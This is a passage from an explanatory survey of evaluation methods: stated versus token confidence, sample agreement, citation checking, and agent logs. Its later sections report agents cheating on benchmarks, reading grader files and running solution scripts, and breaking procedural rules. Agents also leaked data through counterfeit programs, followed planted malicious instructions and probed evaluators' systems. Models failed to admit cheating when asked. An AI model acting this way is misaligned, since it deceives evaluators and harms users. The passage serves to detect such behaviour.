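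Reading these numbers as estimates of correctness may be a mistake. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probability was no better at predicting the choice than at predicting correctness.

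A model that abstains below some confidence level would produce this pattern even if its stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for, in the four models that answered without reasoning first. What remained still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether its answer was correct (0.49). This is good evidence that stated confidence partly measures a model's readiness to stand by an answer. In models that reason before answering, though, stated confidence was better than token probability at picking out right answers in four of the seven comparisons where Kumaran had both.

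### The same answer can have very different token probabilities

Studies disagree about which signal is best. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 open models on multiple-choice questions and found that token probability was the best calibrated signal and the models' stated confidence numbers were the worst. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one option whether or not it was right, which made token probability almost useless as a measure of confidence.

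Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, investigated how much the measuring procedure could determine the results of such comparisons. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which gave 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each. One prompt asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. For every question, they then held fixed the answer, the stated probability, and the label marking the answer right or wrong.

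One experiment fed the same answer back to the model after different preceding text, so that only the token probability could change. The preceding text ranged from the bare question to the full prompt that had produced the answer. The average token-probability score for the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt.

To see what this did to the comparison, they computed the gap between the signals,

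g = M(stated confidence) − M(token probability),

where M is either ECE or AUROC. In ECE, the average size of the gap after the bare question was .304, and changing the context moved it by .287. In AUROC, the gap was .145 and it moved by .189. The better signal flipped in 8 of the 20 settings under each metric, counting only flips that were clear of statistical noise.

The AUROC result is more surprising, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and would not change if the context raised every score without reordering them. The token score's AUROC rose from .568 after the bare question to .757 after the full prompt, while that of stated confidence stayed at .702. An evaluator would therefore find that stated confidence ranks answers better than token probabilities read after the bare question, but worse than those read after the full prompt.

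The bare question is a poor baseline, however, because it doesn't ask for a short answer, so the model is unlikely to begin with a terse guess. When Kim and Kang instead used a baseline prompt that asked for a short guess and did not mention confidence, the shifts fell to .113 in ECE and .050 in AUROC, and no clear flips remained. Most of the original shift therefore came from the instruction about how to answer. When the models saw lettered options and answered with a letter, the AUROC shift averaged .043 and the better signal never flipped. The shift was at least as large in models of up to 72 billion parameters as in the smaller ones, but the study didn't cover closed models or reasoning before the answer.

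Other choices had smaller or less consistent effects. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer moved the ECE gap by .181 after the bare question but by only .005 after the full prompt. When the researchers supplied the answer, stated confidence also differed by .114 between two accepted spellings of the same correct answer, but was only .056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one.

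Kim and Kang recommend that reports of such a comparison include the full prompt, the context in which the token score was read, the method for combining tokens, the rule for marking answers correct, and both ECE and AUROC. If the score will decide whether a system shows its own answer, they advise reading the score in the prompt that produced the answer. An interface that returns token probabilities with each reply already provides the score in that context.

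### Agreement can be agreement on a mistake

Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to expect agreement among samples to be calibrated in a base model, which has only been trained to predict text. If the majority answer were right only 60% of the time on questions where 70% of samples agree, the model could predict its training text better by moving some probability away from those answers. Training should make such an easy improvement. The argument doesn't apply to models trained further to follow instructions. In the paper's experiments, base models that answered directly were well calibrated, but models that were instruction-tuned or used chain of thought were not.

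Müller and colleagues reached a more favorable result for the models people use. They collected 685,000 long responses from up to 20 models, with ten samples per prompt, and compared four measures of confidence on the instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Only agreement among the samples was well calibrated. They say this measure would fail if the model repeats the same error, the question has several valid readings, or the grouping step misjudges which answers mean the same thing.

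Repeated errors were common in Ding's study. It used 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. A small check on Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, found 36% of its high-agreement answers wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found the same problem in financial questions. Qwen3-8B repeated 82% of its answers in all eight resamples, and almost a quarter of those were wrong.

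Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Müller and colleagues had models reason at length and, on multiple-choice questions, judge each option separately. Ding asked GPT-4.1 to choose directly among four options. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned first, its error rate at high agreement fell from 39% to 28%. Ding also shuffled the options and found that GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across orderings in only 56% of cases, so some of the apparent confidence was a preference for a position. Evaluators can reduce this problem by shuffling the options between samples.

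*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), an evaluation of medical question answering, calls its agreement score a measure of "answer stability". That is a better name than "confidence", at least until someone has checked the score against an answer key for the same model and kind of question.

### Calibration as users read it

Users seldom see any of these numbers. They read "probably", "I'm not certain", or a sentence with no hedge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that people rely on the text, so evaluators should assess the confidence it expresses in its own right.

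An evaluator can measure confidence from free text, even with a single reply per question, by having readers estimate how sure the system sounds. The evaluator then compares these estimates with the system's accuracy. Language models can do some of the rating. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), ratings by a group of models had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings. If readers took the assistant's 100 unhedged answers to be 95% certain, its perceived calibration error would be 0.26. Unlike a filled-in 100%, the 95% would be measured, but it would depend on the readers as much as on the assistant.

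Readers differ in how much confidence they think a phrase conveys. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to give a range for the confidence conveyed by each phrase in a set. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to phrases of low certainty, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to phrases of high certainty. These differences are only suggestive, because the study had at most ten people per language and used different phrases in each, but a system could plausibly be calibrated for one audience and overconfident for another.

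Perceived confidence is the right thing to measure when asking whether users will trust wrong answers, but it isn't enough to assess honesty. Suppose the assistant answers 4 grams in 55% of samples and 3 grams in the rest, each time without hedging. Readers' ratings would show that it sounds certain, and repeated sampling would show that its answer is unstable. The evaluator needs both to find the mismatch, and even then an unstable answer doesn't prove that the assistant hid a doubt. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most leading models of the time, including GPT-5, expressed confidence poorly in words, but that careful prompts brought the results close to those of other methods, so some of the mismatch depends on how the model is instructed.

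### The case for reporting calibration as standard

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports or model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks in each but no calibration scores. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey. They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat its absence as a methodological flaw. They argue that calculating the score requires only a confidence value for each answer and whether the answer was correct, and that most benchmarks already provide both.

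The proposal is sound for short answers, but that last claim is too optimistic. Although benchmarks generally supply the verdict, the confidence value depends on the interface and on the evaluator's choices, and Kim and Kang's results show that those choices can reverse a comparison. A leaderboard column that listed one model's token probabilities beside another's stated percentages would be worse than no column, because readers would take the two numbers as comparable. A usable standard would require the same confidence signal and prompt for every system. It would also require AUROC, because a system could get a perfect ECE by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that researchers still have to define both confidence and correctness for long open-ended answers.

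### What repeated sampling can replace

When answers are short and have a clear meaning, agreement among repeated free-text answers can replace a missing confidence value for some uses. The hospital could send a pharmacist any question for which the assistant's doses vary across samples. With an answer key, it could also measure how often the assistant is right at each level of agreement and use those rates for similar questions later. It may also be able to stop sampling early. In Ding's data, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in error.

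Sampling can't recover the confidence that the assistant would have reported, so it can't test whether those reports are honest or calibrated. It also can't expose an error that the assistant makes every time. If the assistant has learned a wrong dose, fifty replies will all agree on it. Token probability and stated confidence may also be high, so the evaluator still needs a reference answer to detect the error.

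## What can citations establish about an answer?

Citations are supposed to show where a system got its answer, which a reference answer can't do even when it reveals a wrong dose. In the drug-dose example, the passage the assistant cites from the hospital's guide supports its answer of 4 grams. But the assistant may never have opened the guide, or it may have opened it but would have answered 4 grams without it. A citation therefore raises four questions, and each needs different evidence.

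| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | A pointer that the evaluator can follow, such as a web address or a document name |
| Does it support the claim? | The claim and the text of the cited passage |
| Did the system consult it? | A retrieval log, which records the searches and the documents that reached the model |
| Did it influence the answer? | Another run with the source removed or changed |

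### Does the source exist?

An evaluator can test a cited web address by requesting the page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this for ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the cited addresses failed to load. They then looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed. The addresses without one, 3% to 13% of all citations, were probably invented.

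This split helps diagnose why links are dead. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's research agent were dead, but roughly two-thirds of those had archived copies, which suggests that the agent had found real pages through an outdated index. For four other OpenAI models, none of the dead links had archived copies. The systems tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and the problem is fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of dead links fell below 1%.

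Existence checks can be wrong too. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never copied looks invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which had put the share of fabricated references in survey papers about language models at 17%. When the researchers reread the reference lists from the papers' source files, they found that about 0.14% of references were fabricated. The rest of the 17% came from errors in extracting and classifying the citations.

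### Does the source support the claim?

The standard measures of support come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and it computes two scores:

- Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, read together, imply it. Otherwise it scores 0.
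- Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without help.

Suppose the assistant writes four sentences about paracetamol. The first cites the drug guide, which supports it. The second cites the guide, which supports it too, and an unrelated hospital newsletter. The last two have no citations. Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 2/3, or 67%, because only the newsletter citation is irrelevant.

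The two uncited sentences score 0 even if the assistant copied them word for word from the guide. If it had left out every citation, its recall would be 0, the same as if every citation had been wrong. Gao and colleagues justify this rule by observing that almost every sentence their models wrote contained information that needed a source. The rule is fair for a benchmark about citing, but a low recall can reflect missing citations, unsupported claims or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

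In 2023, ChatGPT had a recall of 74% on ambiguous factual questions and 51% on open-ended "how" and "why" questions. The automatic scores matched human judgments fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision.

Several evaluations from 2026 use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday digital tasks, GPT-5.4 compares each claim with the web page submitted for it and labels the claim "matched", "partial match" or "not matched". On 90 claim-page pairs, its average kappa with two human annotators was 0.71, compared with 0.81 between the two annotators.

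The choice of judge can change measured citation accuracy by several percentage points. *EJAI* (2026) tests an assistant that answers questions about data centers and environmental justice, and its citation accuracy was 89.1% with GPT-4o as judge and 84.4% with GPT-6 Astra. Astra is the newer model, but on a sample of 185 items it agreed with the human raters less often than GPT-4o did (82% against 87%). Judges can also produce similar totals while disagreeing about individual citations. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two automatic checkers found support for 51% and 52% of 9,226 cited claims, yet they gave opposite verdicts on a quarter of them. An evaluator could use either checker to estimate the overall rate, but should be wary of using one to decide whether a particular citation supports its claim.

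Researchers also use the word "groundedness" for different measurements. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, had a model rate from 1 to 5 how well an agent's claims matched the output of its tools. This requires access to the agent's trace. The average rating was 3.7. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, a study of an internal assistant at Bloomberg, define groundedness as support from source documents. But they count an answer as grounded if it cites at least one document from a list that experts drew up for the question, so an answer could pass even if it misreports the document.

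### Did the system consult the source?

An organization that runs its own retrieval can compare an answer's citations with the documents it retrieved. Kabra and colleagues did this for about 500 real employee questions. When a simple prompt asked for citations, 31% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 18% from Llama-3.3-70B cited at least one address that retrieval had not returned. When the prompt demanded a citation after every sentence, the figures rose to 54% and 23%. The researchers then added a step that kept a passage only if its wording matched a retrieved document, and the invalid addresses disappeared.

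An outside evaluator often has to trust the provider's log. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the search logs with the citations for about 14,000 answers that 11 search-enabled models gave in the spring of 2025. For GPT-4o models, 7% of the citations pointed to pages missing from the search log. Either the model had recalled those addresses from training or OpenAI had trimmed the log. Strauss and colleagues suspect trimming, because the GPT-4o logs otherwise listed almost exactly the pages that the answers cited.

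If they are right, such a log can't reveal a source that the model read and left out. In the drug-dose example, the manufacturer's label with the 3-gram limit would be missing from the log. The opposite gap was also common. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers, although their logs listed a median of four sites. So a missing citation is poor evidence that the system consulted nothing.

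### Did the source influence the answer?

A model can retrieve a page, cite it correctly and still have written the answer from memory. Researchers call such a citation correct but unfaithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can produce identical text whether it used the source or its memory, and concludes that testing for faithfulness requires looking at the model's internal computation. That is true of a single run, but an evaluator who controls the sources can also change them and run the system again to see whether the answer changes.

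Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, use this idea as one of three layers of measurement. The first layer is whether the answer is right. The second, citation fidelity, is whether the titles of the cited documents match those that the benchmark lists as evidence. The third is influence, which they estimate by removing one document at a time and regenerating the answer. On 7,405 questions that require facts from several documents, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 53.5% correctly and had an average citation fidelity of 71.6%. It therefore often cited the right documents and still got the answer wrong. (Matching titles doesn't show that the passage supports the claim, so this is a weaker test than ALCE's.)

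Faizan and Alharthi left the influence test out of the full run because it takes 11 runs per question. They report it for one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two expected documents. But when they removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn, one cited document fell below their threshold for influence and seven uncited documents were above it.

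The example is less striking once one looks at the score, which is

φ = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations).

The influence score runs from 0 to 1, and the average over the ten documents was 0.97, so even the lowest score must have been at least 0.65. Removing the cited document with "weak" influence therefore also changed the output a great deal. The threshold is normally the median of the ten scores, so the labels mostly rank large changes against one another. A small model that rewords its answer whenever its prompt changes would produce the same pattern. The case shows that an answer can have a perfect citation score even when its sensitivity to the documents doesn't match its citations, but it's weak evidence that the seven uncited documents shaped the answer's content.

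A deeper problem with removing a source is that the answer may stay the same even if the assistant had used that source. Suppose the hospital deletes the paracetamol page and the assistant still answers 4 grams. It may have ignored the page the first time, or it may have used the page and then relied on memory once the page was gone.

Changing the source works better, because the page and the model's memory then give different answers. The hospital could edit a test copy of the guide to say 3.5 grams. An assistant that answers 3.5 has used the guide, while an answer of 4 probably came from memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports this test on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, mostly using changed dates. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation,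 about the same share as for claims from the passages.

These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share attributed to memory was 4.6% when they moved it by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. Some of the models may have read the passage and rejected an absurd date, which the test would count as answering from memory. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model reported the edited value but also gave the original and output a note that the source seemed wrong.

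Abbas and colleagues then tested whether methods requiring fewer resources could identify which claims the model had made from memory. Measuring how much less likely a claim became when one passage was removed did only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. An automatic support checker did no better than chance. They attribute this to the structure of the problem, because a model that answers from memory will pick a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary use, where memory and source usually agree and even a perfect support checker would find no mismatch. It fits their experiment less well, because after the edit the cited passages no longer contained the value that the model had given from memory. A good checker should have detected that mismatch, so at least part of the failure was due to the checker.

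Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's sentence into a passage the model had not cited, then ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and had cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage. This shows that these models' citations depend partly on matching words, but it doesn't show that the original citation was unfaithful in each of those cases.

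Their study also shows why such tests need a control run. In one variant, they planted the words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited that passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected passages that it cited. With the words added, it cited the passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, a rate that would look alarming without the control.

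All these tests require control over what the model reads. A hospital can edit its own guide, but an evaluator can't edit the public web pages that a provider's search tool returns. If the system's answers vary from run to run, the evaluator also needs several runs with each version of the source.

### From citations to receipts

Sánchez (2026) argues in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that evaluators should ask for more than a citation, which is a pointer that the model supplies. They should ask for a receipt, a pointer that a third party can check against a fixed copy of the file, separately for each claim. The reader must be able to open the document and run the software that produced the receipt.

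The argument accompanies an audit of six leading models on 41 questions about an invented collection of financial and insurance documents. Each model could search the files with ordinary software tools and had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of evidence files. The models had only the documents needed for the answer in the "clean" condition and the full collection, including irrelevant files, in the "buried" condition. Each model attempted every question three times in each condition.

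| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, buried | Wrong answers given freely, clean | Wrong answers given freely, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | 17.1% | 9.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | 9.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | 13.0% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | 14.8% | 32.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | 17.1% | 25.2% |

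Sánchez labels the last two columns "CW", for "confident wrong", but they count every wrong answer a model gave before its search budget ran out, whatever confidence it stated. This makes Claude Fable 5 look more accurate than it was, because it ran out of budget on 55% of the buried questions. Its rate of 5.7% excludes the errors it made when forced to answer. Including those errors, it was wrong about 22% of the time.

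The stated confidences are a better guide to how many errors were confident. In the buried condition, 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence, and for 120 of them (72%) it was 80 or more. However, the grader looked for the expected text inside each answer and rejected some correct answers in unexpected formats. Under a provisional rescoring, the share fell to about 50%. The effect of burying the evidence is also less certain than it appears in the table. After Sánchez removed two defective questions, the fall in accuracy was clearly larger than sampling noise for only two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

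Many wrong answers in the audit came with high confidence, which is good reason to think confidence can't replace evidence. The audit is less informative about receipts. The models listed their evidence files, but the scores cover accuracy, confidence, effort and cost, not whether the files supported the answers. Even a valid receipt would show only that the source exists and supports the claim. An assistant could answer from memory, then search for a file that agrees and supply a receipt that passes every check.

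### What can an evaluator do with uncited prose?

If an answer has no citations, the evaluator can look for evidence. The usual method is to split the answer into claims small enough to be true or false on their own, search for sources on each, and judge whether the sources support it. For example, "The maximum is 4 grams in 24 hours, or less for people with liver disease" contains two claims, and a source might support one and contradict the other. FActScore, a 2023 method that Faizan and Alharthi describe, checks long answers this way.

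Some evaluators combine citation checks with their own searches. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long research reports, the judge picks out claims that could affect its verdict. The verification step opens the pages the report cites for those claims, then runs a limited search if those pages aren't enough. An evaluator who does this should record the two results separately, because a claim supported only by the search still has a bad citation.

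Failing to find support for a sentence is weaker evidence against it when the search is poor. ALCE included a version of ChatGPT that answered from memory, and a separate program then attached the closest passage it could find to each sentence. On the ambiguous factual questions, this version was almost as accurate as the one that read the documents (38% against 40%), but its citation recall was only 27%, against 74%. When Gao and colleagues read the outputs, they found many correct sentences that didn't resemble any retrieved passage. An evaluator who counted every unsupported sentence as false would have badly underrated the model.

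Finding a source that supports a claim is evidence that the claim is true, but it does not show whether the system relied on that source or on any source. In the same experiment, the attached passages supported about a quarter of the sentences, even though the model had seen none of the passages.

If the evaluator controls the documents, though, the value-editing test also works on uncited prose. The hospital can change the dose in its test copy of the guide to 3.5 grams and ask the question again. If the assistant now answers 3.5 grams, it must have read the guide, even if its reply is one sentence with no citation.

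## What do agent logs and reasoning text show that the final answer hides?

Changing the dose in the hospital's guide shows whether the assistant used the guide, but not what else it did before it answered. An agent can break a rule and still return a perfect result. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a score based on output would miss such violations.

Researchers gave agents ordinary jobs, such as redacting a document or transcribing a recording. For each job, the agent could choose among three programs with similar names, inspect their code and run one. All three produced the same correct output, but one, which the researchers call a functional counterfeit, also did something the task didn't allow, such as sending data elsewhere. The tests ran in a sealed environment, so no data actually left it. The researchers compared the agent's output with the expected output,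 and separately checked a log of which program had run and what it had done.

Four models made 180 runs in the main experiment. All 180 outputs were correct, but 27 of the runs (15%) triggered the forbidden effect. An evaluator who graded only the outputs would report a score of 100% and couldn't identify the violations, because clean and compromised runs produced identical outputs.

The log also showed that all 27 failures occurred in the 60 runs where the counterfeit was at the top of the randomly ordered list of three programs. Every failure was among the 79 runs in which the agent looked at one program and ran it without opening the others. When the researchers told agents to compare all three programs before choosing, the failures with the counterfeit at the top fell from 27 in 60 to none. The instruction was less effective in a version where some runs had the offending code in secondary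 files, and it made almost no difference on two new tasks.

A larger test covered 20 models and 1,500 runs. The agents completed the task in 1,412 runs and triggered the forbidden effect in 167, all of which also produced a correct output. Some models with equal output results behaved very differently. Kimi K2.5 and its successor Kimi K3 each completed all 75 tasks, but K2.5 ran the counterfeit 22 times and K3 never did.

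Seven of the 20 models, including K3, never ran the counterfeit when they had a choice of programs, but that record depended on having a safe program to choose. When Xu and colleagues offered these seven only the counterfeit, they ran it in 55 of 175 cases (14 of 25 for K3, 3 of 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol).

These rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the researchers planted a counterfeit in every run they counted. The log check also covered only effects they had listed in advance. The failures are closer to carelessness than to disobedience, because the agents didn't set out to break a rule. But in all 27 cases, the agent had opened the file that contained the evidence and ran the program anyway.

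### Rule violations behind perfect scores

In SINGED, someone else's program caused the violation, whereas *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) looks for rules that agents broke themselves. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check the agent's trace against them. The researchers applied it to 424 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark that grades the final state of a company's database and what the agent finally told the customer.

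Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score in 58 runs, but it broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). Its most common violation by far was a minor one, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which it did 449 times across 128 of its 140 runs. It also did arithmetic 11 times without the calculator its instructions required. Other violations were more serious. Seven times, OpenAI's o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying who the customer was.

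One of Claude's runs shows how mixed these findings can be. A customer with seven flight reservations wanted to cancel the two that clashed with others. Claude canceled the right two, and the benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex scored the run 85 out of 100 because Claude had made some subjective remarks, combined text with tool calls, and not looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. The confirmation step came from a plan AgentPex had generated for the task, so it's debatable whether Claude broke any rule by skipping it.

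AgentPex's flags seem reliable where people checked them. Human reviewers looked at 13 evaluations in which it had found violations of the output rules and agreed with all of them. But this small check covered only one of the three customer-service domains, and the models are now old.

The study also shows that an evaluator needs the log to judge the agent's conduct and the database to judge whether it did the job. AgentPex's score for following the output rules separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of only 0.68. Sharma and colleagues explain that some database errors aren't reliably visible in the conversation.

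### What logs reveal about the test itself

Logs can also show that a score is misleading. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total, and used language models to search some of the logs. In eight cases, agents on a web-research benchmark had found its published answers instead of doing the research. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details.

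They also found that one of the agents they had tested, a sample agent from the official code for an airline benchmark, had real test items in its prompt. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used logs from 13 models to search this airline benchmark for tasks that agents had failed unfairly, then checked each candidate by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model could complete five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%.

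Most of that increase came from removing the faulty tasks, which made up half of the benchmark. The models had passed almost none of them, so dropping them nearly doubled the average. The search was also one-sided, because it was limited to tasks with scores that were too low. Still, a benchmark on which half the tasks are faulty is a poor guide to what the models can do, and the pass rates alone didn't show why.

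The same logs showed a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had similar benchmark scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer pushed the agent to make an exception to the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

Better benchmarks could solve part of the problem. In the airline case, a careful review of the answer key might have caught many of the faults before any agent ran. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find, especially in long tasks. A better benchmark would also help less with conduct such as giving in to a customer, which depends on the agent as well as the test.

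Shortcuts matter even when the agent succeeds, because a benchmark is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and the shortcut may not exist there. If an agent finds the answers online, a company learns that it can search, but learns little about whether it can do unpublished research.

A third objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the language models evaluators rely on to read long logs also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues accept this, but argue that recognizing a specified behavior in a log is easier than performing the task, and they recommend checking the models' labels against human ones. How much checking is enough depends on the claim. One confirmed incident proves that an agent can delete a database, but estimating how often it does so also requires knowing how many incidents the models missed.

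### How often do agents cheat?

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched transcripts of past evaluations for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. Several language models read each transcript, along with the score and the intended solution, and rated their confidence that the agent had cheated. People then confirmed every reported case of successful cheating.

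| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of runs in which cheating led to success (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Finding the solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfying the tests without fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (security flaws) | Producing the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

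These are minimum figures, because the reviewers may have missed cases, but they suggest that cheating inflated most of these scores very little. Attempts were much more common than successes, as CAISI also reports. Every model in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one security puzzle, and none of the guesses worked. Evaluators can largely ignore failed attempts when measuring a model's capability, but they need to count them when measuring whether it follows the rules, and the final score doesn't record them.

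*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's security tests, and that more capable models didn't consistently do so more or less often. For GPT-5.4, the rate of attempts was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This rate can't be compared directly with CAISI's lower figures, because AISI counted attempts on different tasks and used a broader definition of cheating that includes any action outside a task's scope.

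### What the agent's log leaves out

One of AISI's cases was discovered through a security alert instead. A model was working on a task that a setup error had made impossible, and it triggered the alert when it tried to gain access to AISI's own evaluation systems. The alert came from those systems, so it didn't depend on the model's description of its actions.

An agent's own log records nothing smaller than a single action, such as one command. If the agent runs a helper script, the log contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files the script opened or the computers it contacted. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) sets out to fill this gap. In an example the researchers constructed, a script copies private files to an outside server and then performs the check the agent expected. The agent's log has one entry for this, a command that finished successfully.

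Checking the final state of the computer usually won't reveal that an agent read a private file, because reading a file changes nothing that such a check normally examines. Suppose a company's booking agent runs a script that opens a private file but uses nothing from it. The ticket is correct, the file is intact, and the log lists only the script's name, not the files it opened.

AgentSpy runs the agent on an isolated virtual machine and records activity from outside the agent, at the operating-system level. It captures the programs that start, the files they open and the network hosts they contact, for the agent and everything it launches. In one run, an agent used a few lines of code to look up seven article titles. The agent's log showed this as one action, while AgentSpy recorded 35 connections to the article database.

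| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | How the model describes what it did | Anything that it leaves out or misdescribes |
| The agent software's log | Messages, tool calls and results, in order | What a program did after the agent started it |
| The operating system's record | Programs, files and network connections, including those of helper scripts | The purpose of an action, and what happened on other computers |

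The model's own account is the weakest of these sources. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the conduct as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily a lie, but an evaluator still can't use it in place of a log.

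Bühler and colleagues tested what the outside record adds by running three models three times on each task in a set. They kept the 88 model-task combinations in which all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers then read AgentSpy's reports and flagged 16 combinations (18%) because the agent did something unrelated to the task in at least one run, and 15 (17%) because it reached the result without using some or all of the guidance supplied.

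"Unrelated" covers a wide range here. Half of the 16 involved network access that nobody had requested. One of these was a web search by an agent assigned to find fabricated citations, which many people would consider part of the job. In six others, which are more troubling, DeepSeek V4 Flash read the files the benchmark uses to grade the task. In two tasks, it ran the benchmark's own solution script instead of working out the answer. A grader who saw only the test results would have counted all of these as successes.

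Even with a fuller record, somebody still has to decide what counts as a violation. In a separate test, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the guidance for 25 runs and left them out of another 25. The agent carried out the instructions 18 times. AgentSpy's rules caught 14 of these and raised no false alarms. The four misses all involved the same attack, which changed a setting in a folder the agent was allowed to write to. No rule covered that kind of change.

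Outside observation also requires the evaluator to control the machine, so it can't cover a search that runs on a provider's servers. If the booking agent connects to a ticket site, the record shows the connection but may not show which ticket the agent bought. The evaluator needs the agent's log or the ticket site's records to find that out.

### Reasoning text as evidence about intent

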